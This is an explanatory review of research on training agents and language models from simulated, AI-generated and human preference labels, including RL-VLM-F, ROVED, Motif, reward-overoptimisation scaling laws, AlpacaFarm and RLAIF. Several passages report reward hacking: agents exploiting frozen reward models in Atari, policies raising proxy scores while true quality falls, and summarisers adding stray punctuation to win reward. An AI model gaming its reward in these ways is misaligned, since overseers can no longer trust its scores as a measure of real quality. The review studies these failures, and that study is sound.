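The first three rows are normalised scores and the next four are success rates, so the average is only a rough comparison. The whole gap comes from Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Without the two Walker2d data sets, the averages are 75.2 with simulated labels and 75.6 with human ones.

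Luu and colleagues call the drop on Walker2d slight. That is fair for the medium-replay data, which record a partly trained agent's practice, because results there vary between runs by as much as the drop. On the medium-expert data, half of which come from an expert, the 17-point drop is far larger than the variation between runs.

The paper does not explain the drop. The true reward in these tasks includes a penalty for energy use, which viewers can't see, but this may not be the reason, since Hopper has the same penalty and showed no drop. The small number of labels could also be responsible. If the human tests used 10 labels, as the main experiments did, one disagreement with the true reward would affect a tenth of them, and VOTP would spread it to many of the pairs it labels automatically. With simulated labels on this data set, about 94% of the automatic labels agreed with the true reward.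 The paper does not give the matching figure for human labels, which would help show whether the disagreement began with the people.

People had the clearest advantage on Hopper's medium-replay recordings, a data set the table leaves out. Simulated labels had not worked there, but with Kim and colleagues' human labels VOTP scored 91, slightly above the 88 of an agent trained directly on the true reward. The true reward was therefore good enough to train on, even though the simulated labels computed from it did not work.

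The way episodes end may partly explain this. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and a fixed bonus for every step upright would cancel out in comparisons between clips of equal length, so simulated labels would not reflect the value of staying upright. A person who marks down a robot that is about to fall supplies some of that missing information. But the same reasoning applies to Walker2d, where simulated labels worked well, so it can't be the whole explanation.

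### Do the same algorithms win?

Researchers mostly use simulated labels to decide which algorithm is better, so it would not matter if human labels lowered every algorithm's score, as long as the ranking stayed the same. The paired experiments provide little evidence on whether it does. Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method only in runs with oracle labels. Ibarz and colleagues used human labels for one of their methods, and Luu and colleagues used them only for VOTP in the seven paired tests.

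Knox and colleagues compared two methods using both simulated and human labels, and the regret-based method did better with each. In the simulated tests, on 100 randomly generated delivery maps, each method learned from labels that fitted its own assumption about raters. With human labels, both methods learned from the same answers, and neither assumption was exactly right. That change could easily have reversed the ranking but didn't, though this is one comparison on one kind of task.

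The Hopper data sets allow a rougher check with more methods. Luu and colleagues tested nine methods on the medium-replay recordings with human labels and on the medium-expert recordings with simulated ones. VOTP and FTB, a method that generates improved recordings, finished in the top three both times, and the bottom two methods were also the same. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.87.

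The scores of individual methods still changed a lot. With simulated labels, SURF, which trains a reward model partly on labels the model guesses itself, scored 66, and a plain reward model scored 89. With human labels, they scored 9 and 37. Both the recordings and the raters changed between these tests, so it is impossible to tell how much of SURF's drop is due to the human labels.

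## Neural networks as simulated raters

A trained network, unlike an oracle, can provide feedback on tasks that have no reward formula. Given a sentence describing the goal, it can compare two pictures of a half-folded cloth or two summaries of the same text.

A neural network's errors also differ from those of B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which mislabels one pair in ten at random. With random errors, correct labels outnumber wrong ones for any sort of pair, so the reward model can average the errors out. But if a network mistakes a drawer's dark front for an open drawer, it will mislabel almost every pair in which the drawer looks like that. The reward model then learns the mistake along with the task, and more labels from the same network only reinforce it.

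### Comparing pictures of a task

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, took their labels from a vision-language model, a network that receives images and text and writes text in reply. Their program works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program saves a picture of the scene after each step.
2. At intervals the program draws random pairs of these pictures. On the robot-arm tasks it draws 40 pairs every 4,000 steps.
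3. The vision-language model receives both pictures and a one-line goal, such as "to open the drawer". It describes each picture and any difference between them that matters for the goal.
4. A second prompt contains this description and asks for a single number: 0 if the first picture is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference or the description is unsure.
5. The program discards the pairs marked −1 and fits the reward model to the rest with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
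6. The agent trains on the reward model's output, and the program recomputes all stored rewards after each refitting, as in PEBBLE.

Only the line stating the goal changes from task to task. For the arm tasks, however, the researchers also moved the camera so that the object was near the centre of the picture, started the gripper close to the object, and made the robot transparent so that it would not be a distraction.

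Each "clip" here is a single picture. Christiano and colleagues had found that single frames require many more comparisons than clips do, and the label budgets are accordingly larger, with up to 20,000 labels for an arm task compared with 700 for a robot in 2017. A single picture also leaves out motion, so a motionless upright pole looks the same as one swinging through the upright position. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to tasks in which images show how well the task is going.

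Averaged over five runs, agents trained on the vision-language model's labels did about as well as agents trained on labels computed from the true reward in six of seven tasks. The exception was folding a cloth. The other six were balancing the pole in CartPole, three Meta-World arm tasks, and two tasks with soft or liquid materials (straightening a rope and moving a glass of water).

When the robot had to sweep a cube into a hole, the neural network's labels worked better than the oracle's. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the true reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do. An oracle bases every label on the true reward, so it reproduces flaws like this one.

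Google's Gemini-Pro was the rater for most tasks. It did poorly on the cloth task, so the researchers switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V there, but its usage quota limited them to 500 labels. Having so few labels may explain part of the shortfall on that task.

Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in true progress between the two pictures. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on all seven tasks, and the model generally made fewer errors and was less often unsure as the difference grew. In this respect it resembles a Bradley–Terry rater. But an error rate doesn't show whether the wrong labels on close pairs cancel out or are biased in the same direction, which determines how much harm they do.

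When the researchers plotted the learned reward along an expert's run, it was noisy but still peaked where progress was greatest, except on the sweeping task. That was also the only task where the agent did better than it did with labels from the true reward. As in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, how closely the learned reward matched the true one did not reliably predict performance.

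#### Comparisons or scores

The same vision-language model can also give a picture a score from 0 to 1. Reward models fitted to these scores produced worse agents on every task. On the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses absolute ratings, and reports that they are a more effective way to use the model's feedback than comparisons. The failure on the drawer task may therefore have come more from how Wang and colleagues asked for and fitted the scores than from scoring itself.

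CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a sentence, can provide scores with less computation. Of the seven tasks, it solved only CartPole. Even that success would be weak evidence that its scores work if episodes ended when the pole fell, because the ending itself would reveal the task.

### ROVED: a cheap rater and an expensive one

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use a CLIP-type network more effectively in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. Their method, ROVED, has the network label most pairs and sends a selection of the uncertain ones to a more reliable rater.

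The low-compute network converts a picture into one list of numbers and the task description into another. Because it was trained on captioned images, it produces similar lists for matching pictures and sentences. The reward for a picture is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program adds up these rewards over each 50-step clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. Agents trained on these rewards alone had no meaningful success.

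ROVED therefore checks each label against the reward model it is training. If the reward model gives the labelled answer a probability p, the measure of disagreement is −ln p, and two thresholds decide what happens to the label:

| Disagreement | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Keeps the label |
| Between the thresholds | Treats the pair as uncertain and may send it to the better rater |
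| Above the upper threshold | Reverses the label |

The upper threshold is 3 ln 10, or 6.9, so the program reverses a label only if the reward model gives it less than one chance in a thousand. The lower threshold moves during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s$$

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the program kept last time, s is the spread of the disagreement across pairs, α is 0.5, and β_t falls from 3 to 1. If ρ and s are both 0.5, the threshold starts at 2.44, and the program keeps any label to which the reward model assigns a probability of at least 9%. Once β_t reaches 1, the threshold is 1.44 and the minimum probability is 24%. The filter is more lenient at first because the reward model's predictions are a poor guide to label quality early in training.

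Training starts with 250 labels from the better rater. After that, the program draws 128 pairs every 3,000 steps and sends at most 32 uncertain ones for relabelling. The new labels train both the reward model and small extra layers on top of the weaker network. These layers also help predict which action led from one picture to the next, and this training adapts them to the way the robot moves. Without the adaptation, success rose at first and then declined.

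ROVED treats a pair as uncertain when the weaker network and the reward model disagree on it. If the reward model has already learned one of the network's consistent mistakes, the two will agree and ROVED won't send the pair to the better rater. The initial 250 labels and the adaptation make such shared mistakes less likely.

#### How many labels it saves, and whose

On eight Meta-World tasks, with five runs each, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many labels from the better rater. The reduction was larger on three harder tasks, at 63.5% for pressing a button, 66.6% for sweeping the cube into the hole and 80% for opening a drawer. When the lightweight network had already adapted to opening a door, ROVED matched PEBBLE on the drawer with 2,500 labels instead of 25,000. That 90% reduction apparently excludes the labels already used for the door.

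Ghosh and colleagues call the better rater an "oracle" and define it as a person or a vision-language model, but they don't say which gave the labels in the main experiments. They tried PEBBLE with up to 30,000 labels per task. At a thousand labels an hour, five runs of that size would take a person 150 hours, so the labels probably came from a program that read Meta-World's true reward, as in most work with PEBBLE. If so, the savings are in simulated labels, and the experiments don't show whether people's labels would correct the weaker network as well.

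In one set of tests, the better rater was certainly a network, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the prompts from RL-VLM-F. Ghosh and colleagues halved the number of labels it gave, from 20,000 to 10,000, without loss of performance on the few tasks they tried. Each label took about five seconds, so this cut the waiting time from 28 hours to 14. The faster network gives a label in less than a hundredth of a second. ROVED saves time and money in this setup, but it treats any consistent error in Gemini's labels as a correction.

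### A language model's opinion of NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the game NetHack using only text. The player explores a dungeon that the game generates anew each time, fights monsters and collects items. On 10 to 20% of screens the game prints a short message, such as that the player has killed a monster, is starving or has bumped into a wall. The rater, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2, compared pairs of these messages, with no access to the screen itself.

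Llama 2 was prompted to summarise its knowledge of NetHack and analyse the two messages before choosing one or neither. If the reply contained no clear choice, the program queried the model once more, and it dropped the pair if the second reply was also unclear. It recorded identical messages as a tie without querying the model.

The program then fitted a reward model to the labels and converted its output r for a message into the agent's reward:

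$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r / N^{\beta} & \text{if } r \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. If β is 1, a message worth 1 the first time is worth 0.5 the second time and 0.1 the tenth. The threshold ε removes low rewards, which are mostly noise from an imperfect rater. Unlike ROVED, Motif never updates its reward model during the agent's training. Frozen reward models led to reward hacking in several Atari games. Dividing by N prevents at least the simplest kind, in which the agent triggers the same high-reward message over and over.

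Agents trained only on the reward learned from Llama 2's labels reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score rewards going down to new levels, so the score-trained agents hurried into parts of the dungeon where the monsters were too strong for them. The agents trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and stayed alive longer.

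In the hardest task, the agent gets a reward from the game only for finding a character called the Oracle, who is more than five levels down. Agents with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, and Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier progress on this task without human demonstrations.

The true reward slightly influenced the labels. The messages came from recordings of agents trained on the game score for up to a billion steps, so they covered events that such agents encounter. Llama 2's training data also presumably included a good deal about NetHack, an advantage the model would not have with a new game.

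The paper also describes "misalignment by composition", in which an agent trained on the sum of two rewards can fail at the task one of them describes, even though the other reward produces sensible behaviour on its own. Testing a learned reward by itself is therefore not enough if the agent will later receive another reward too.

### A reward model that counts as the truth

Researchers can check a network's labels against a true reward in Meta-World and NetHack, but essays and summaries have no true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used one reward model's scores as the true reward. They wanted to measure how far one can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse, which requires far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people.

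Their gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, where it had learned from human preferences. The experiment goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both responses, and the program always labels the higher-scoring one as better. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which a tenth serve for testing.
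3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels. They are the proxies.
4. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters improves its responses according to a proxy's score alone.
5. The gold model scores the results, and no one uses these scores for training.

The improvement in the fourth step comes from either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of the model's responses match their starting values and grows as they move away from those values. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

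#### The fitted formulas

As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. A large α means that optimisation brings rapid gains at first, and a large β means that the proxy's errors soon reduce those gains.

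In an example of best-of-n with invented coefficients of 1 and 0.25, the gold score is about 0.75 when the program picks the best of 6 responses. It peaks at 1.00 with about 150 responses and falls back to 0.75 with 22,000. The proxy's score rises throughout, so an experimenter who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. The formula for the gold score under reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d, where it predicts an infinitely steep rise.

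Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. They also found that:

- Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and for both methods β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels helped.
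- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
- Adding a penalty for divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so divergence from that point can't be used to compare the two methods.

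#### What fresh labels would do

All the proxies stayed frozen while the language model trained on them, much like the frozen reward models that Ibarz and colleagues tested on Atari. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what would happen if the proxy learned from new labels along the way. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold score is

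$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Fresh labels therefore add βd ln k. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds would put the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high, and that forty rounds would increase both forty times. This growth can't continue forever, and the researchers expect the formula to fail once the rounds become short enough, but they did not run the experiment.

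#### How far the result carries over

The gold model's mistakes count as correct by definition. If it overrates confident but false answers, a language model that learns to give them gets a higher gold score, even though a person would judge its answers to be getting worse. The gold model and the proxies also have the same architecture and come from the same family of pretrained models, so they may well make similar mistakes. For both reasons, performance by human standards could start to fall before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work.

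*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In place of a gold score, it used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it better.

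*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the gold-model experiment as its closest predecessor. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no formula for the effect. Their 2022 paper therefore shows only a general trend, not how many more labels a given amount of optimisation requires.

### Simulated annotators who disagree

Unlike the gold model, which gives the same answer every time, people contradict each other and themselves. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that imitates this inconsistency. Language models from OpenAI's paid service, including GPT-4, compare pairs of answers to everyday instructions. The researchers created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the wording and format of the prompt, and the examples in it. For training, the simulator also reverses 25% of the labels at random.

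People also compared answers, as a check on the simulator. Before the random reversals were added, the simulated pool agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, and another person agreed with that majority on 66%. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, so choosing a simulator by agreement alone would mean dropping the other simulated annotators and the random reversals.

The researchers kept both the noise and the pool of simulated raters because of their effect on training. With human labels, answers improved for a while and then got worse as the program optimised harder against the reward model. The noisy pool reproduced this decline. When a single GPT-4 prompt served as both rater and judge, answers did not get worse, and the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than the output of PPO, a reinforcement learning method, whereas human judges had preferred PPO's.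 A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have picked the wrong method and trained it for too long.

Dubois and colleagues measured inconsistency by how often a fourth answer differed from the majority of the other three. This happened 35% of the time for people, 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool and 43% for the pool with reversals. The pool with reversals is therefore somewhat less consistent than the people it imitates.

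They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which fails sooner under optimisation. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold model's score fall sharply even with noise-free labels. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, and they optimised much further. Noise probably makes the decline start earlier, and the single GPT-4 prompt might also have led to a decline if the optimisation had gone on longer.

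#### The same ranking, but worse models

AlpacaFarm provides evidence that the game and robot experiments lack, because it trained and judged several methods once with simulated labels and once with human ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.98 across all the systems tested, including finished products such as ChatGPT, for which only the judge changed. For the six models that the researchers trained themselves, it was 0.94 because one neighbouring pair swapped places.

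Only four of those six learned from preference labels, and they ranked in the same order both times: PPO, best-of-1,024, a method that trains on best-of-n answers, and plain training on the preferred answers. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four methods, all of which start from the same small language model.

The simulated judges had systematic biases. They scored GPT-4 and ChatGPT about nine points higher than human judges did, and Davinci001, an older OpenAI model, eight points lower. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove such gaps. Simulated and human judges both preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 selection raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

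The simulator that best imitates people was not the best source of labels for a finished model. Human judges compared several models' answers with those of Davinci003, a stronger OpenAI model:

| Model | How often people preferred its answers |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| PPO, noisy pool | 43% |

Training on feedback from the noisy pool of annotators brought no benefit, so Dubois and colleagues recommend using the pool to compare methods and a single consistent annotator to train a model that people will use.

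### Reward models trained on AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked whether a language model's labels can replace human ones in practice. They used PaLM 2 L, the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, as the rater and trained the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones.

The program asked PaLM 2 which of two responses was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". For summaries and helpful replies, PaLM 2 first wrote an explanation of its choice, because this raised its agreement with people on those tasks. The program asked each question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averaged the results. If PaLM 2 gave response A a probability of 0.9 when it was listed first and 0.5 when it was listed second, the label for A would be 0.7. The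 reward model was trained directly on these fractions, so labels near 0.5 had less influence.

Swapping the order of the responses was necessary because the order affected which one the model chose. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, almost always the first. PaLM 2 XS did so on 56%, almost always the second. Because the cause of this systematic error is known, a researcher can design the procedure to remove it, but averaging the results from both orders does not correct a bias toward long answers.

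| | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of AI labels with human labels, best prompt | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74% | 68% | 70% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| People preferred the AI-label policy to the starting model | 71% | 63% | – |
| People preferred the human-label policy to the starting model | 73% | 64% | – |
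| Harmless responses, AI-label policy | – | – | 88% |
| Harmless responses, human-label policy | – | – | 76% |

The differences between the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels were not statistically significant for summaries and helpful replies, and people chose each about half the time in direct comparisons. The policy trained on AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness.

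On summaries, PaLM 2 agreed with the human annotator 78% of the time, but the researchers measured this only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which are easier. Human annotators agree with each other 73 to 77% of the time, but that is an estimate for the whole data set, so comparing the two figures probably overstates how well PaLM 2 did relative to humans.

Agreement with people also did not reliably predict the final result. Labels from a simpler prompt gave a reward model with 78% accuracy, compared with 74% for the main experiment's prompt, but the policy trained on them was worse. When PaLM 2 XS supplied the labels itself, they agreed with people's only 63% of the time, yet people still preferred the resulting summaries in 68% of comparisons with the starting model's.

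Part of each of these gains comes from longer summaries. The trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. After a statistical correction for length, the preference for the AI-label policy over the starting model fell from 71% to 59%, and for the human-label policy from 73% to 61%. Both fell by 12 points, which is more than half of the apparent improvement over an even 50% split.

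Lee, Phatale and colleagues also trained a summarizer without a reward model. PaLM 2 XS rated each new response from 1 to 10, and its average rating became the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a summarizer that used a reward model trained on the same rater's labels. One likely reason is that the rater judges each new response directly, whereas a frozen reward model goes out of date.

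#### When a response ends

Writing is a variable-horizon task too, since the language model's output determines when the response ends. In a game or on a robot, an undetermined constant in the reward could therefore favour long or short episodes. It can't in the experiments of Lee, Phatale and colleagues, because the reward model scores a response only once it is complete. Every earlier word or part of a word earns 0 and there is no discounting, so the constant adds the same amount to every response, whatever its length.

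Adding 5 to every score raises the scores of a 20-word response and a 200-word response equally, so the ranking of responses stays the same. Gao and colleagues could therefore shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero, without the harm that a zero average can do to a walking robot.

The labels can still introduce a preference for length, as they did in AlpacaFarm. Reward hacking can also affect the end of a response. The trained summarisers often added stray full stops or spaces after the last sentence, possibly because the reward model scored such endings slightly higher. The researchers deleted these before showing the summaries to people.

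### Mixing human and AI labels

The raters in these experiments are several generations old, so their agreement rates describe models that few people would now choose. The use of AI labels has since grown. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI feedback began with pairwise comparisons, and the same judging set-up is now also used to evaluate models and to provide rewards from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't check.

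*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, describes the AI rater as a replacement for the probability that a person would prefer one response to another. It then matters how closely the replacement matches people and how its bias affects the policy trained on it. The review also reports 2026 work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a limited number of good human ones, and proves mathematically that the method can recover human preferences.

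A small number of human labels might be enough to correct most of an AI rater's bias. Suppose an AI rater picks the longer of two answers 65% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. Another 100,000 AI labels would make the estimate of the AI rate more precise but provide no information about the human rate. With 400 human labels, the estimate of the human rate would have a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect the ten-point gap and correct for most of it.

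Pooling the labels may achieve much less. Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Pooling treats both kinds of label as equally trustworthy, so the larger set and its bias dominate. Correcting for bias requires knowing which labels came from people, and it can remove only biases that show up in the pairs people judged.
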